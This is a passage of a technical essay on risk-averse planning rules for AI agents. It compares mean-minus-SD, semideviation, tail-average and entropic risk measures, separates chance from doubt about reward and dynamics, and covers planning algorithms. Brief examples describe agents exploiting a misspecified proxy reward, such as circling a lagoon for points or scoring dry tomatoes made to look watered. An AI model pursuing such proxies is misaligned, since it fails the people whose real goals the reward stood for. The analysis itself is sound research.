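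A defender of the rule might replace the expected-utility axioms with others. *Mean-Variance Utility* gives necessary and sufficient axioms for four kinds of preference that add a function of the mean to a function of the variance. Any such preference ranks gambles with the same mean and variance equally, so the defender has to accept that the jackpot is no better than the accident. Giving up the independence axiom is a respectable position in decision theory, but it is much harder to justify turning down the free ticket.

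### When returns are well behaved

If all returns are normally distributed, the agent can't prefer a dominated plan, whatever the value of α. Two normal distributions with different SDs have cumulative curves that cross, so neither dominates the other. If the SDs are equal, the plan with the higher mean dominates and also has the higher J. For returns that are symmetric but not normal, the guarantee is weaker. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2001) proves that the rule respects dominance for α up to 1.

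The assumption that returns are normal easily fails, because a random draw between two normal returns is usually not normal. A robot that gives even odds to two reward functions may predict a return distribution with two separate peaks. In finance, John Chipman and Baron answered that an investor never needs to draw at random between two assets, because holding some of each is better for anyone who is risk-averse, and a portfolio of jointly normal assets is itself normal. This answer doesn't apply to a robot choosing between two routes, because it can't take half of each.

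Another defence doesn't need normality. For a smooth utility function and returns not too far from their mean,

E[u(G)] ≈ u(μ) + ½u″(μ)σ²

where u″, the second derivative, is negative for a risk-averse agent. Levy and Markowitz (2009), in *Approximating expected utility by a function of mean and variance*, which first appeared in 1979, tested how well this kind of approximation works. For various utility functions and historical return distributions, an investor who knew only the mean and variance of each could typically do very well by the standard of expected utility. They had considered only choices among a finite number of distributions, as *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984) notes before taking up the same question for the infinitely many portfolios an investor can assemble.

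In *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility* (2014), Markowitz complains that critics treat normal returns or quadratic utility as necessary for mean-variance analysis, when they are only sufficient. He argues that a careful choice among the plans with the best combinations of mean and variance comes close to maximising expected utility. In *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, Whelan (2026) derives a portfolio proportional to the classical one without either assumption, by expanding utility around the investor's risk-free wealth. Adding a third-order term left the portfolio's composition essentially unchanged.

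These results about variance partly extend to the mean-minus-SD rule, because a plan that is best under that rule with a positive SD is also best under some variance penalty. It is difficult, however, to choose an α that suits the stakes. Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility and starts with 100 points. The jackpot ticket raises its expected utility by 0.00953, and the approximation gives 0.00951. If the agent starts with 1 point, the true gain is 0.24 but the approximation gives −0.43, so an agent relying on it would refuse the free ticket. Investment returns are mostly small compared with an investor's wealth, so the evidence from finance is of little use for judging an agent whose plans include a rare and enormous payoff.

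One could also remove all dominated plans before applying the rule, as Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat proposed in reply to Borch. The agent would then discard the certain 0 and keep the ticket. But if the certain return is 0.01 instead of 0, the ticket no longer dominates it, because the ticket usually returns less. An agent with α = 0.5 would still choose the certain 0.01 over the ticket, which scores −0.5. This choice doesn't violate dominance, but it requires very strong risk aversion, since taking the ticket could lose the agent at most a hundredth of a point. Removing dominated plans also requires the full distribution of every plan's return, which removes much of the advantage of needing only the mean and standard deviation.

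### Penalising only the shortfall

A more thorough repair is to replace the SD with the downside semideviation, which counts only returns below the mean:

semideviation(G) = √E[max(0, μ − G)²]

The jackpot ticket falls short of its mean by 1 with probability 0.9, so its semideviation is √0.9, or about 0.95. The accident lottery falls short by 9 with probability 0.1, so its semideviation is √8.1, or about 2.85. An agent that subtracts λ times the semideviation from the mean accepts the free ticket for any λ up to 1.05, but prefers the accident lottery to a certain 0 only for λ below 0.35.

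Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that this rule respects dominance whenever λ is at most 1. For first-order dominance, suppose some of a plan's outcomes rise, none falls, and its mean rises by m. Each outcome's shortfall below the mean can then grow by at most m, so the semideviation also grows by at most m. With λ no higher than 1, the increase in the penalty can't exceed the gain in the mean. By contrast, raising the jackpot by 1 point adds 0.1 to the mean but 0.3 to the SD.

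Their theorem also covers second-order dominance, the weaker ordering on which all risk-averse agents with increasing utility functions agree. The limit on λ can't be higher than 1, because a free ticket that returns 0 with probability q has a positive score only when λ is below 1/√q, which approaches 1 as winning becomes less likely.

The repair limits how cautious the agent can be. For symmetric returns the semideviation is the SD divided by √2, so the maximum weight of 1 corresponds to an α of about 0.71. A designer who wants the caution of α = 2 would have to give up the guarantee. The repaired rule also still violates independence, because the shortfall is measured from the mean, which changes when the agent mixes plans. At λ = 1 the jackpot ticket is worth the same as a certain 0.051, but a coin flip between the two is worth 0.039.

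The semideviation may not be a better guide than variance to expected utility for ordinary investments. According to a CFA Institute book review, Markowitz used a century of market data to approximate logarithmic utility with semideviation, tail averages and other alternatives, and found that none improved on variance.

### The worst-case rule, the tail average and entropic risk

Three other ways of being cautious do without the SD altogether. Under the worst-case rule, an agent considers a set H of hypotheses and gives each plan the score

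W = min over h in H of E[G | h]

If each possible outcome counts as a hypothesis, this is the lowest possible return. The free ticket then scores 0 and the accident −8. Probabilities don't affect the score once a hypothesis is in the set, so the accident would still score −8 if its chance were one in a million. Petrik calls this approach simple but "overly conservative".

The tail average over the worst fraction e of outcomes is also called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 how to compute it by maximising over a single number z:

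CVaR = max over z of { z − (1/e) · E[max(0, z − G)] }

For the worst 20 percent of the accident lottery's outcomes, the best z is 2 and the result is 2 − 5 × 0.1 × 10 = −3. This is correct because the worst 20 percent consists of a 10 percent chance of −8 and a 10 percent chance of 2. Petrik warns against a common shortcut, which is to average all outcomes at or below the 20 percent quantile. Here the quantile is 2, so the shortcut averages every outcome and gives the ordinary mean, 1. The free ticket's tail average is 0 for any e up to 0.9.

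Entropic risk is the certain return that an agent with exponential utility, u(G) = −exp(−θG), values as highly as the gamble:

Ent = −(1/θ) · ln E[exp(−θG)]

The positive number θ sets the degree of risk aversion. Because this utility function is increasing, an agent that maximises entropic risk always takes the free ticket. Its preferences also satisfy independence, because it ranks plans by expected utility.

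| Score | Jackpot | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Mean minus SD, α = 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Mean minus semideviation, λ = 1 | 0.05 | −1.85 |
| Worst case | 0 | −8 |
| Tail average, worst 20% | 0 | −3 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 1 | 0.11 | −5.70 |

Only the mean-minus-SD rule scores the free ticket below a guaranteed return of 0. The worst-case rule and the tail average both score the ticket at exactly 0, so they would need a tie-breaker, such as the mean, to give the agent a reason to take it.

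Entropic risk is close to the mean minus a multiple of the variance when θ is small. To see this, expand the exponential to second order:

E[exp(−θG)] ≈ 1 − θμ + ½θ²E[G²]

Since ln(1 + x) ≈ x − ½x², the logarithm is approximately −θμ + ½θ²(E[G²] − μ²), and the bracket is the variance. Multiplying by −1/θ gives

Ent ≈ μ − (θ/2) · Var(G)

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) uses the same expansion to explain how the exponential brings risk into the objective. The variance formula is exact for normal returns. Other returns add further terms, the first of which is θ²/6 times the average cubed deviation from the mean. That average is 72 for the jackpot and −72 for the accident. At θ = 0.1 the variance formula gives 0.55 for both lotteries. The cubic term moves the jackpot up to 0.67 and the accident down to 0.43, close to the exact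 values in the table. At θ = 1 the variance formula gives −3.5 for the free ticket, whose true entropic risk is 0.11, so the approximation brings back the dominance problem that entropic risk avoids.

*Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) uses the jackpot lottery in a small demonstration. The agent chooses between the jackpot, a 50 percent chance of 4, and a certain return of 1. A risk-neutral agent chooses the 50 percent chance of 4, which has a mean of 2, and a sufficiently risk-averse agent takes the certain 1. The switch happens at θ of about 0.61 with entropic risk and at α = 0.5 under the mean-minus-SD rule. Both rules behave sensibly here. Passing up the jackpot for a certain return equal to its mean is merely cautious, and the SD becomes a problem only when the certain return is much lower than that mean.

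Entropic risk can also be read as a worst case. Noorani and colleagues give a theorem showing that it equals the lowest value, over all alternative models, of the expected return under that model plus 1/θ times the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's own model. For the jackpot ticket at θ = 0.1, the least favourable model lowers the chance of winning from 10 percent to 3.9 percent. A higher θ lowers this chance further, but never below zero, so the score always corresponds to a possible model.

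### Properties that matter to a planner

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties that a measure of risk should have, and calls a measure coherent if it has all four. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (Delage, 2025) states them for costs. For returns, they require that a plan that never does worse doesn't score lower (monotonicity); that adding a constant to the return adds it to the score; that multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies the score by it (scaling); and that the sum of two returns scores at least as high as their two scores added together. The mean-minus-SD rule has all of these except monotonicity, which it violates in the free ticket example. The tail average and the worst-case rule are coherent. Entropic risk isn't, because it lacks the scaling property.

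Artzner and colleagues also showed that every coherent measure is the worst expected value over some set of probability distributions. This result does not cover the mean-minus-SD rule because, for large enough α, the rule's set would have to include negative probabilities.

An agent that acts over many steps also benefits from what Petrik calls the tower property. With this property, the agent can score what follows each possible next state, then score those scores as if they were returns, and get the same answer as scoring the whole plan at once. This lets the agent plan backwards from the last step.

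| Rule | Respects dominance | Scales with reward | Allows step-by-step planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus SD | no | yes | no |
| Mean minus a multiple of variance | no | no | no |
| Mean minus semideviation, λ ≤ 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes |
| Tail average | yes | yes | no |
| Entropic risk | yes | no | yes |

Replacing the SD with the tail average therefore solves the dominance problem but does not make planning easy. An agent could plan backward by applying the tail average separately at every step, but Delage notes that such nested measures can be hard to interpret. Petrik adds that they approximate the tail average of the total return poorly and can give different scores to two policies whose returns have the same distribution.

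Entropic risk avoids this, but its results depend on the units of reward. At θ = 0.1 the accident lottery scores 0.41, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed 0. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10 and keeps θ the same, the lottery scores −57 and the agent refuses it. Petrik considers entropic risk often impractical for this reason. But no other family of measures has the tower property, depends only on the distribution of the return, and changes by exactly the constant added to the return. Within that family, the only risk-neutral or risk-averse measures that also scale with reward are the mean, which is the limit as θ approaches zero, and the worst case, which is the limit as θ grows without bound.

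## Chance in the world and doubt about the reward or the model

All of these rules start from the agent's predictive distribution for the return, which mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance that remains even when the agent knows exactly how its environment works, as with a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the environment or the reward that more information could remove. The standard deviation combines both, so whether penalizing it protects against a badly written reward depends on how much of the spread comes from doubt about the reward.

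### Splitting the variance

Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses about a plan. The expected return is 12 under one and 4 under the other, and under either of them chance gives the return an SD of 3. The law of total variance splits the variance of the return into two parts:

Var(G) = E[Var(G | h)] + Var(E[G | h])

Here h is the true hypothesis. The first term is the average variance within a hypothesis, which is 9. The second is the variance of the expected returns across hypotheses, which is 16 because both expected returns lie 4 away from the overall mean of 8. The total variance is 25, so the SD is 5. If the agent learned which hypothesis was true, the SD would fall to 3.

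The formula follows from writing G − μ as (G − m) + (m − μ), where m is the expected return under the true hypothesis and μ is the overall mean. Squaring this sum and averaging gives the formula's two terms plus a cross term, which is zero because G − m averages to zero under every hypothesis. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with using the law in 2018 to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in a model's predictions.

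The variances from chance and doubt add, so an SD of 3 from chance and an SD of 4 from doubt give a total SD of 5, not 7. In a noisy task, doubt can therefore have little effect on the SD penalty. If the SD from chance were 30, the same doubt would raise the total SD only from 30 to 30.27 and lower the plan's score by 0.27α. Without any chance, it would lower the score by 4α. A variance penalty with weight β avoids this problem because the doubt lowers the score by 16β in either case.

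Over repeated trips, bad luck on one tends to cancel good luck on another, but a mistaken belief affects every trip in the same way. At the fork, the robot gets stuck in the mud one time in ten. It might know this rate exactly, or it might give even odds to never getting stuck and to getting stuck one time in five. For a single trip, the predictive distribution is the same in both cases, so the score is too. If the robot has to commit to 100 trips in advance, the SD of the total is 30 when it knows the rate and about 104 when it doesn't.

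### What each penalty buys

*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists three sources of randomness in reinforcement learning: the rewards, the transitions and the agent's own policy. An agent may also doubt the reward function or its model of the dynamics, meaning how actions change the state. *EUBRL* (2025) calculates these two kinds of doubt separately and then combines them.

Penalizing the variation in return that comes from chance makes results more consistent from one run to the next, while penalizing the variation that comes from doubt about the dynamics protects the agent from errors in its own model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent planning with a learned model searches for actions with a high predicted return, and so tends to find actions whose return the model overestimates.

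Only doubt about the true reward bears directly on a misspecified objective. If the agent is certain that its proxy reward is correct, its predictive distribution depends on the proxy and the dynamics, not on the true reward. Two designers who wrote the same proxy but wanted opposite things would get agents with the same SD for every plan. A penalty on chance alone therefore can't reveal that the proxy is wrong. It could even strengthen the agent's preference for a bad plan, such as circling in the lagoon, if that plan earns points more reliably than racing.

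For the robot that gave a 10 percent chance to u = −10, by contrast, the standard deviation of the return came entirely from doubt about the reward. A large enough α would make that robot take the longer route.

Doubt about the dynamics can sometimes serve as a proxy for doubt about the reward. A robot that has never encountered lava has no data on its reward, and probably can't predict what it will do either. The proxy fails when the robot has learned the dynamics but not the reward. For example, a robot that has often driven over flower beds can predict exactly how they behave under its wheels without having learned that its owner minds.

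### Estimating the spread

If the agent has a posterior over hypotheses, it can draw K of them at random and simulate the plan under each. Let mₖ and vₖ be the mean and variance of the return under hypothesis k, and let m̄ be the average of the means. Then

doubt ≈ (1/K) Σ (mₖ − m̄)²

chance ≈ (1/K) Σ vₖ

and the SD for the mean-minus-SD rule is the square root of their sum. The agent has to simulate each hypothesis many times, or chance will pass for doubt. In the example with expected returns of 12 and 4, one simulated run per hypothesis would put the variance due to doubt at about 25 instead of 16. The method also misses anything that none of the hypotheses allows for. If every reward function under consideration treats lava as dirt, more samples won't help.

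An exact posterior is rarely available for neural networks, so researchers usually train an ensemble instead. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains 100 dynamics models independently on the same data and then maintains a probability for each. A simpler approach is to give all the models equal weight. If model m predicts that action a in state s leads to f_m(s, a), *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the average prediction and the disagreement as

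μ(s, a) = (1/M) Σ f_m(s, a)

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

For dynamics models, u measures spread in the next state, which might be in metres or degrees. To get an SD in units of reward, the agent has to run the whole plan through each model and compare the returns. Reward models already disagree in units of reward, but the agent still has to add up each model's rewards before comparing them. Suppose there are two reward models, and on each of ten steps one is 1 point above their average and the other 1 point below. The SD of the return is 10 if the same model is always higher and 0 if they alternate, even though they disagree by the same amount at every step.

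*UNIQ* (2026) applies a mean-minus-SD rule to an ensemble of value estimates, subtracting κ times their SD from their mean. The paper treats ensemble disagreement as a reliable sign of unfamiliar data, but rescales it because its scale depends on the task. That dependence matters for α, whose advantage was that it kept the same meaning across tasks. If an ensemble's SD is only half what it should be, an agent with α = 2 behaves as if α were 1. Reward models for language models also come in ensembles, and *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses disagreement among three of them as a sign of unfamiliar inputs.

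The agent can also learn the distribution of returns directly. In distributional reinforcement learning, a network predicts the quantiles of the return. One such network captures chance but says little about doubt, so Clements and colleagues proposed an ensemble of them in 2020. If θ is the return that network ψ predicts at quantile level τ, *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) gives their split as

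chance = Var over τ of (average of θ over ψ)

doubt = average over τ of (Var of θ over ψ)

The two parts add up to the same total as before, but the split can differ. Suppose one network predicts a certain return of 8 and another predicts even odds of 2 and 14. Both means are 8, so the earlier formula attributes the whole variance of 18 to chance and none to doubt. The quantile formula attributes 9 to each, because it counts disagreement about how risky the plan is as doubt. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the variance of the means gives an incomplete picture when hypotheses differ in shape. The choice of formula matters to an agent that penalises the two sources differently, but not to one that penalises only the total SD.

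### Confident agreement far from the data

These estimates can be much too small in unfamiliar situations, where the agent needs them most. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) studies a problem with two regions. In the first, every label is a fair coin flip. In the second, a hidden bit determines the label with 90 percent reliability. No number of examples from the first region would reveal anything about the bit, but a few from the second would leave little doubt about it. Similarly, a robot that has driven only on grass and dirt needs a different kind of data to remove its doubt about lava.

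Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. The true epistemic uncertainty about the second region, measured as mutual information, stayed at 0.3681. The ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035, because each network had learned the best single forecast, even odds, which left almost no disagreement between their forecasts.

This collapse happens when training leads every network to the same hedged forecast. An ensemble that fits one fixed dataset exactly has a different problem. Young proves that, for linear models, its disagreement is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling that scale would quadruple the estimated variance even though the data stayed the same.

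Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested disagreement among three networks that predicted how a scene would change as a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position grew to 2.79 times its usual size, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13 percent. All three networks had learned not to use information about how the block had been moving, which was the main evidence that the floor had changed. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not fix this.

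Disagreement was more useful under familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with the error was 0.56 one step ahead and fell to 0.22 by 15 steps ahead. The experiment covered one task, and the three networks had only about 5 percent of the training steps of the published model they copied, so the exact figures may not hold for other tasks or longer training.

A long simulated plan can drift back to familiar states when the real one would not. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found this in a common type of model that learns from images. Disagreement shrank as the simulation drifted towards familiar states, even as it moved further from what would really have happened. Where those states had high rewards, the model overestimated the return. For an agent following the mean-minus-SD rule, the mean is then too high and the SD too low, and both errors make the plan look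 better than it is. Khan and Šiljak did not see the same drift in their model. Disagreement kept growing over 50 steps, but it became a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

Chance also makes doubt harder to measure. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 result that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than guessing once the data contain substantial real randomness.

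Reward ensembles can also fail when their training labels are wrong. If people rate a garden highly whenever the tomatoes look watered, every model trained on their ratings can learn to give high reward for dry tomatoes that have been made to look watered. The standard deviation across the models is then small because they all share the same error.

### One penalty or two

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should treat chance and doubt alike. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) argue in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* for a single measure of risk that covers both. Their example is an automated taxi whose worst journeys result from both unknown traffic conditions and bad luck at the lights. A long delay matters to the passenger whichever caused it. "Bayes-adaptive" means that the agent plans with its beliefs as part of the state, so it takes into account what it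 will learn on the way.

Their agent maximises the average total return over the worst fraction e of outcomes. They prove that this equals the expected return against an adversary who can make any course of events up to 1/e times as likely. With e = 0.2, the adversary could make a bad model five times as likely, or make it twice as likely and bad luck within it two and a half times as likely. In a navigation task with unknown travel times, the agent averaged 27.76 over its worst 20 percent of episodes, against 21.46 for a risk-neutral planner. Its overall average was lower, at 38.33 against 50.16.

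The same researchers extended the idea to offline learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. In *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022), their algorithm 1R2R simulates experience with an ensemble of models and makes transitions to low-value states more likely, whether the uncertainty comes from differences between the models' predictions or from randomness that the models predict. On one dataset for the simulated hopper, 1R2R scored 92.9, compared with 55.3 without risk aversion. On the corresponding datasets for two other robots, risk aversion made almost no difference. The simulators are deterministic, so the hopper's gain came from avoiding places where the model was unreliable. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) also guards against both kinds of uncertainty jointly.

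Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, give the two sources opposite signs. Their planner, RAZER, adds the following to the cost of a plan:

w_c · Σ √(chance variance at step t) − w_d · Σ √(doubt variance at step t)

The RAZER planner avoids states where the outcome depends on chance, but seeks out states where its model is uncertain, because visiting them provides data to improve the model. It measures both kinds of uncertainty by the variance of the predicted state at each step, not by the SD of the return. In a maze with three bridges over lava, random gusts of wind blow across the shortest bridge. A planner that only averaged costs over simulated trajectories reached the goal in 58 percent of 50 runs. With the penalty on chance, RAZER reached it in up to 96 percent. When the weight on this penalty was too large, the agent became so cautious that it moved only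 slowly.

Both planners in that comparison used the same model, trained on data gathered by an agent with the bonus for doubt. The improvement from 58 to 96 percent is therefore evidence for penalising chance. A separate test supports seeking doubt, because agents with a larger bonus explored more of the maze. RAZER also has an optional safety limit on the probability of entering forbidden states, which applies whether the uncertainty comes from chance or doubt.

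Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply one risk measure to chance and another to doubt about the dynamics. They compare this to a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5 percent but doesn't know the income distribution. The policymaker could blend the possible distributions and look at the bottom 5 percent of the blend. Or the policymaker could calculate the average for the poorest 5 percent under each distribution, then average the less favourable half of those results. Only the second calculation explicitly guards against being wrong about the distribution.

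A designer could separate the mean-minus-SD rule in the same way:

mean(G) − α_c · SD from chance − α_d · SD from doubt

With both weights at 1, the plan with expected returns of 12 and 4 scores 8 − 3 − 4 = 1, whereas the ordinary rule gives it 3. The penalty for doubt is now the same however noisy the task is. A designer worried only about the reward could set α_c to zero and apply α_d to doubt about the reward alone. Rigter and colleagues suggest in the 1R2R paper that future work could adjust the aversion to each source separately, which might help when the estimates are poorly calibrated.

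Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, offer some evidence that it helps to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Their robot arm cleans up its observations when the sensors seem unreliable, and makes smaller movements when the dynamics seem to have changed. It succeeded in 80.4 percent of trials with both kinds of disturbance, against 59.4 percent for a controller that responded in both ways whenever it detected either problem. However, the paper uses "aleatoric" to mean corrupted sensor readings, and the robot cleaned these up using the simulator's true state, which a real robot wouldn't have. The experiment is better evidence for matching the response to the problem than for any particular penalty in a planner.

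Much of the disagreement between 1R2R and RAZER comes from what their agents can do about doubt. An agent with a fixed dataset can't investigate what it is unsure about, so it has good reason to stay away. RAZER's agent can gather more data, and falling into lava in a simulator does little harm. Seeking out uncertain situations makes sense only if the agent can survive them and they resolve its doubt. They often don't resolve doubt about the true reward. A robot that drives across a flower bed learns how the flower bed behaves, but if the proxy reward is its only feedback, it learns nothing about whether the owner minds, so a bonus for that kind of doubt would keep sending it back.

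## How an agent computes a plan under the rule

The agent has to find the plan with the highest score, whichever kinds of uncertainty it penalises. A risk-neutral agent can do this by dynamic programming. It works backwards from the last step, and in each state it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected return from the next state on. This works because expected rewards add up, so a better continuation raises the expected total by the same amount whatever the agent has collected so far. The agent can therefore choose the last action for each state first and never revisit that choice.

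Standard deviations don't add. If two parts of a plan have SDs σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the SD of their sum is

√(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

so the effect of the second part depends on how it varies with the first. A small example comes from Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*. An agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether to collect one more point. If it always takes the point, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and an SD of 0.5. If it takes the point only after receiving 0, its total is always 1. At α = 2 the first policy scores 0.5 and the second scores 1.

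A backward planner never finds the second policy. At the last step it compares a guaranteed reward of 1 with a guaranteed reward of 0 and takes the 1 in both cases. But the best action at that step depends on the reward already collected, which is not part of the state in an ordinary MDP. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may even seek losses to keep the variance small.

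The same difficulty appears when an agent penalises the distance of each reward from the policy's own average. That average depends on what the policy does in every state, so the penalty in any one state does too. *A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes* (2022) explains that the agent therefore can't choose the best action one state at a time and has to search over whole policies.

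### Evaluating a fixed policy

It is much easier to calculate the SD of a policy that someone has already chosen. Sobel derived the equations in 1982 for discounted returns. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s and M(s) the expected square of that return, also known as the second moment. If the agent receives r in state s and moves to s′, its return is r + γG′, where G′ is the return from s′ on. Averaging this expression and its square gives

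V(s) = r + γ · E[V(s′)]

M(s) = r² + 2γr · E[V(s′)] + γ² · E[M(s′)]

and the SD is √(M(s) − V(s)²). For the muddy route, with no discounting, the agent works up this table from the top:

| State | Reward | V | M | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Stuck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mud | −1 | 8 | 73 | 9 |
| Start | −1 | 7 | 58 | 9 |

The entry of 73 is 1 + 2 × (−1) × 9 + 0.9 × 100. The bottom row gives the same mean of 7 and SD of 3 as before.

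The variance also has a recursion, which *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019) writes in matrix form. It looks like an ordinary value equation with a discount factor of γ², in which the variance of the next state's value replaces the reward. An agent can't plan with it as it would with an ordinary value equation, because this "reward" depends on every later action. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) reports Sobel's finding that the equation lacks monotonicity, the property that makes a locally better continuation better overall. In the example with the extra point, both final actions have zero variance, yet the choice between them determines whether the total varies. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that Sobel offered no algorithm for finding the best policy.

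*Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2013) extends the recursion to undiscounted tasks that eventually end. Because V and M obey linear equations, the agent can learn both from simulated episodes, even when there are too many states to list. But the approximations of V and M have separate errors, so the estimated variance, M − V², can come out negative. The paper adds a constraint to keep it positive.

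### Carrying the running total

One way to address the failure of dynamic programming is to add the accumulated reward to the state. The agent then plans over pairs (s, w), where w is its total reward so far, so its action in s can depend on w.

It also needs a final payoff that it can average. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, point out that a policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance also maximises the expected value of G − kG² for some number k. The same is true of the mean-minus-SD rule. J is a convex function of the mean and the second moment, so a policy that maximises J also maximises the straight-line approximation to J at that point. If the best policy has mean μ and SD σ, this approximation corresponds to

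k = α / (2(σ + αμ))

provided that the denominator is positive, which the designer can ensure by adding a constant to every return.

The agent doesn't know μ and σ in advance, so it tries many values of k. For each one, it plans backwards with a final payoff of w − kw² and calculates the resulting policy's J. It then keeps the policy with the highest J. In the example, k = 0.5 makes a total of 1 worth 0.5 and a total of 2 worth 0, so the agent declines the second point. With k = 0.2, the totals are worth 0.8 and 1.2, so it accepts the point.

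Including the running total of rewards in the state enlarges the state space. If rewards are integers between −K and K and the task has T steps, the total lies between −KT and KT, so each original state becomes up to 2KT + 1 states. A task with 100 states, 50 steps and rewards between −10 and 10 then has up to about 100,000 states, which is manageable. If rewards can be arbitrary fractions, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with T. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that rounding rewards down to multiples of δ changes the mean by at most Tδ and the second moment by at most 2KT²δ, so an agent can round more coarsely to plan faster but less accurately.

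Uncertainty about the reward makes this worse, because the agent doesn't know its true total reward and has to track a separate total for each hypothesis about the reward.

### Which problems are hard

Mannor and Tsitsiklis's main hardness theorem applies to an MDP with a fixed number of steps and known probabilities and rewards. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy gives a total reward with a mean of at least λ and a variance of at most v, for given numbers λ and v. An algorithm that always decided this quickly could also be used to solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has a fast method. The result holds for policies that can use the running total or the whole history, with or without randomisation. For policies that use only the time and the current state, the problem is strongly NP-hard, so it stays hard even when all the numbers are small.

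Their proof turns a number puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to divide a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. In the planning problem, a fair coin either ends the episode with a total of 0 or sends the agent through the list, where it must add or subtract each number. The total has zero variance only if the additions and subtractions cancel, so a planner that could always find a zero-variance policy could solve every such puzzle.

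This theorem is about a cap on variance, but the same construction works for the mean-minus-SD rule. If the numbers the agent adds and subtracts total w, the return is w or 0 with equal probability, so J = w/2 − α|w|/2. At any α above 1, this is negative unless w is 0. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the agent can reach 0, because 3 + 5 − 8 = 0. With 3, 5 and 9, the best it can do at α = 2 is w = 1, which scores −0.5. The construction can be adapted to a smaller α by lowering the probability that the return is w. The argument relies on the rule giving a negative score to a chance of a gain with no risk of loss, since otherwise the agent would add every number.

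These results describe the worst case as problems grow. The method of the previous section is practical when the running total takes few values. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms that approximate the trade-off between mean and variance in time polynomial in K and the size of the problem. But exact planning has remained difficult, and *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) described the literature as having no efficient approach to the finite-horizon problem.

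### Searching among sampled plans

Agents with learned models usually settle for a good plan. They generate candidates, simulate them and refine the best. A common way to do this is the cross-entropy method, which Vlastelica and colleagues use in RAZER. Adapted to the mean-minus-SD rule, it looks like this:

```
given: current state s, risk weight alpha, a posterior or an ensemble
start with a broad distribution D over action sequences
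draw K hypotheses about the reward and the dynamics

repeat for a few rounds:
    draw N action sequences from D
    for each sequence a:
        for each hypothesis h:
            simulate a from s under h several times
            record the total reward of every run
        score(a) = mean(totals) - alpha * SD(totals)
    keep the sequences with the highest scores
    refit D to the sequences kept

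carry out the first action of D's mean sequence
observe the new state and start again
```

In one configuration from *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), the agent evaluates 50 ten-step candidates in each of three rounds and keeps the best fifth each time. If it simulates each candidate 20 times, it takes 30,000 simulated steps to choose one real action.

Each simulated run has to use the same model from start to finish. *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (Radic Webster and Flach, 2021) contrasts this with drawing a new model from the ensemble at every step. In the earlier example, where two reward models differ by the same amount at each of ten steps, keeping one model per run gives the correct SD of 10. Drawing a new model at each step gives about 3.2, because errors that would persist in reality partly cancel in the simulation.

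The agent can also misjudge a plan if it simulates too few runs. If the robot simulates the muddy route ten times, it has a 35 percent chance of never getting stuck. In that case, the route scores 8 at every α, which is higher than its true mean. A search through many candidates will tend to pick plans whose bad outcomes didn't appear in the simulations. With 50 runs, the chance of never getting stuck falls to 0.5 percent, but a one-in-a-thousand accident would still usually go unseen.

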